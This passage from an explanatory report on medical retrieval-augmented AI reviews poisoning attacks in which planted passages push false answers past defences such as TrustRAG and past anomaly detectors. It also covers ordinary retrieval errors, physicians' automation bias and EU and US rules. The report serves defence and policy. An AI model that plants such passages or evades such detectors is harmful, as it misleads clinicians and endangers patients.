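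| Adapted TrustRAG | 60 / 11 | 32 / 9 |

With one planted passage, TrustRAG looks useless by the first count and by far the best by the second. The instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased the number of times the model endorsed the false answer from 35 to 61. A hospital could easily add such an instruction, assuming it can do no harm.

The endorsement counts are also uncertain. When Dahal and Xiong compared the judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers on 95 answers, they matched on 64, differed on five and were inconclusive on 26. TrustRAG may also have scored well partly by giving vague answers. On 200 HotpotQA questions without planted passages, the judge could not determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct. A vague reply about a drug dose may avoid repeating the false figure but still leave the pharmacist without a usable answer.

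Detectors that look for unusual patterns in retrieval scores failed when the attacker planted more passages. With thresholds set to flag about 1% of clean searches, two detectors caught 59 of the 60 outputs containing the attacker's answer when the attacker planted one passage, but none of 96 when the attacker planted five. The five passages filled all five retrieval places, so none stood out.

A software error can make measured attack rates misleading. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's program saved only the first line of each answer from the keyword method and found the attacker's answer in 23 of 100. When they recovered the complete answers, they found it in 60.

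The experiments show that a hospital should compare the individual answers a system gives with and without a defence, including answers to ordinary questions. They do not establish which defence a hospital should use, because they used general-knowledge questions and adapted versions of the defences.

### Errors without an attacker

Medical retrieval systems also make many mistakes when no one is attacking them. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts evaluate GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieval, on 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of US medical licensing exams. The experts made 80,502 annotations. The nine who graded the answers were medical residents or clinical fellows.

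Only 22% of the 16 passages retrieved per question were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. To count as relevant, a passage had to support at least one point that the reference answer treated as essential. Together, the retrieved passages supported 33% of these points. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per question.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse:

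| Measure | GPT-4o: change with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B: change with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 points | −1.0 point |
| Individual statements that were correct | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Answers containing every essential point | −2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Essential points included | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

With retrieval, about 62% of GPT-4o's answers had no factual error, compared with 68% without it. The remaining 38% or so contained at least one error, although no one had planted anything. Many of these errors may have been minor, because one wrong statement was enough to fail a long answer. The experts' agreement on factual accuracy was also only moderate.

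The completeness losses show that irrelevant passages can distract a model from what it already knows. When retrieval found no support for an essential point, Llama included that point 44.8% of the time, versus 51.3% without retrieval. Some errors were easy to trace to the retrieved passages. For a question about whether poison ivy spreads between people, the retriever returned material about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character. When asked about the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used that dose for other purposes.

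Subtracting these figures from an attack success rate doesn't give the extra risk, because the two measure different errors. An attacker can choose the most dangerous error and cause it repeatedly, while ordinary errors are scattered across many topics. But poor retrieval helps the attacker, because for the 31% of questions with no relevant passage, a planted passage on the right topic would be the only text that looked like evidence.

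Kim and colleagues improved performance by filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query. With both changes, Llama's accuracy on one set of exam questions was 12 points higher than without retrieval. Like re-ranking, such a filter would probably keep a false passage that is on topic, and removing the irrelevant passages around it might give the false passage more influence.

### Whether doctors and patients catch the error

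Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors use citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system, read the passages it cited and judged whether each one supported the answer. After that, they could change their own answer.

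CORA raised doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% overall, but it put correct answers at risk in the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the second rate runs from about 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign supporting and unsupporting citations at random, so other differences between the questions may have contributed.

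Doctors in the study had to rate every citation and saw the relevant sentences highlighted, so the results don't show how often doctors check citations on their own. The doctors also couldn't see the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so the study couldn't measure the effect of a trusted name.

Checking citations may help even less against a planted passage. CORA's wrong answers came with passages that only seemed to support them, which a careful reader could in principle have noticed. An attacker can write a passage that actually supports the wrong dose, so the doctor would have to question the passage itself to catch the error, for instance by looking up the original drug label. A citation that fails to support an answer doesn't reliably show that the answer is wrong, either. Sivakumar and colleagues classed 33.9% of the responses in one test as "lucky guesses" because the system answered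 correctly although the retrieved passages did not contain the answer.

Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, that group's diagnostic reasoning score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. If the score covers all six cases, the difference was probably larger on the three with altered recommendations.

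Warnings may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, generated using three other language models, scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The trial did not involve retrieval, and if the three rating models read the same planted document, they might rate the wrong answer green.

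Radiologists can also defer to wrong advice about images in front of them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have made readers trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a higher error rate than many deployed tools would have. Still, the result suggests that a radiologist who checks the X-ray will not reliably catch a wrong answer caused by a planted report.

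There is less evidence about patients. Chanda and colleagues cite a finding that people without medical training trusted AI answers more when the answers had citations, even randomly chosen ones, but that research measured stated trust, not health decisions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) notes earlier findings that Google's AI summaries often draw on anonymous forum comments. A patient who follows such a link may find a page that anyone could have written. Patients also usually don't start with a correct answer of their own, unlike the doctors in the 48 cases above.

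The final factor in the formula has no single value. Doctors who already knew the right answer failed to catch the error in 8% of cases when it had no apparent citation support and in 65% when it did. The rate could be higher among people who did not know the answer.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Under the wording adopted in 2024, providers must make these systems resilient to outsiders who try to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to cause model mistakes.

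An altered X-ray clearly belongs in the second category. A planted document is harder to classify, because Article 15 describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, and a knowledge base is not training data. But a retrieved passage becomes part of the model's input, and the general duty to resist outside manipulation probably covers a planted document. Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, but it does not specifically require most of them to keep the logs of retrieved passages needed to trace a planted document.

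These duties do not yet apply. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July 2026. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage.
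- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include medical devices.

Medical-device companies had lobbied for their own set of rules, but the final compromise did not include one, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The AI Act's requirements will apply directly to high-risk medical devices, as Team-NB, the association of device-certification bodies, also notes in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to address IT security and monitor their devices after sale.

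Many question-answering tools may fall outside the high-risk category. Under Annex I, a device is high-risk only if the law requires an outside body to assess it, which excludes some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves. A general chatbot or literature search tool may not be a medical device, because that depends on the purpose its manufacturer states. A doctor may still use such a tool for a treatment decision, even though neither Article 15 nor the device rules cover it.

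The United States draws the line differently. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to health professionals.
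4. It lets them review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A text tool that answers doctors' questions and cites guidelines may therefore fall outside device regulation. This exclusion doesn't cover systems that interpret X-rays or tools that give recommendations to patients, although a tool for patients may still fall outside regulation if its maker does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency applies the conditions. The fourth condition is based on the assumption that doctors can judge a recommendation once they see its basis. Chanda and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption when a wrong answer appears to have support.

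If software does count as a device and can connect to the internet, section 524B of the same Act requires its manufacturer to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates, and supply a list of software components. That list would not reveal a false guideline, because documents in a knowledge base are not software components.

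The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* recommends that manufacturers analyse likely threats and test their defences before seeking approval. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion through altered inputs among the threats. FDA guidance is not binding, unlike the statute. Neither the AI Act nor section 524B sets a maximum attack success rate, so each manufacturer has to decide which attacks to test and what result is acceptable, subject to review by the certification body or the FDA.
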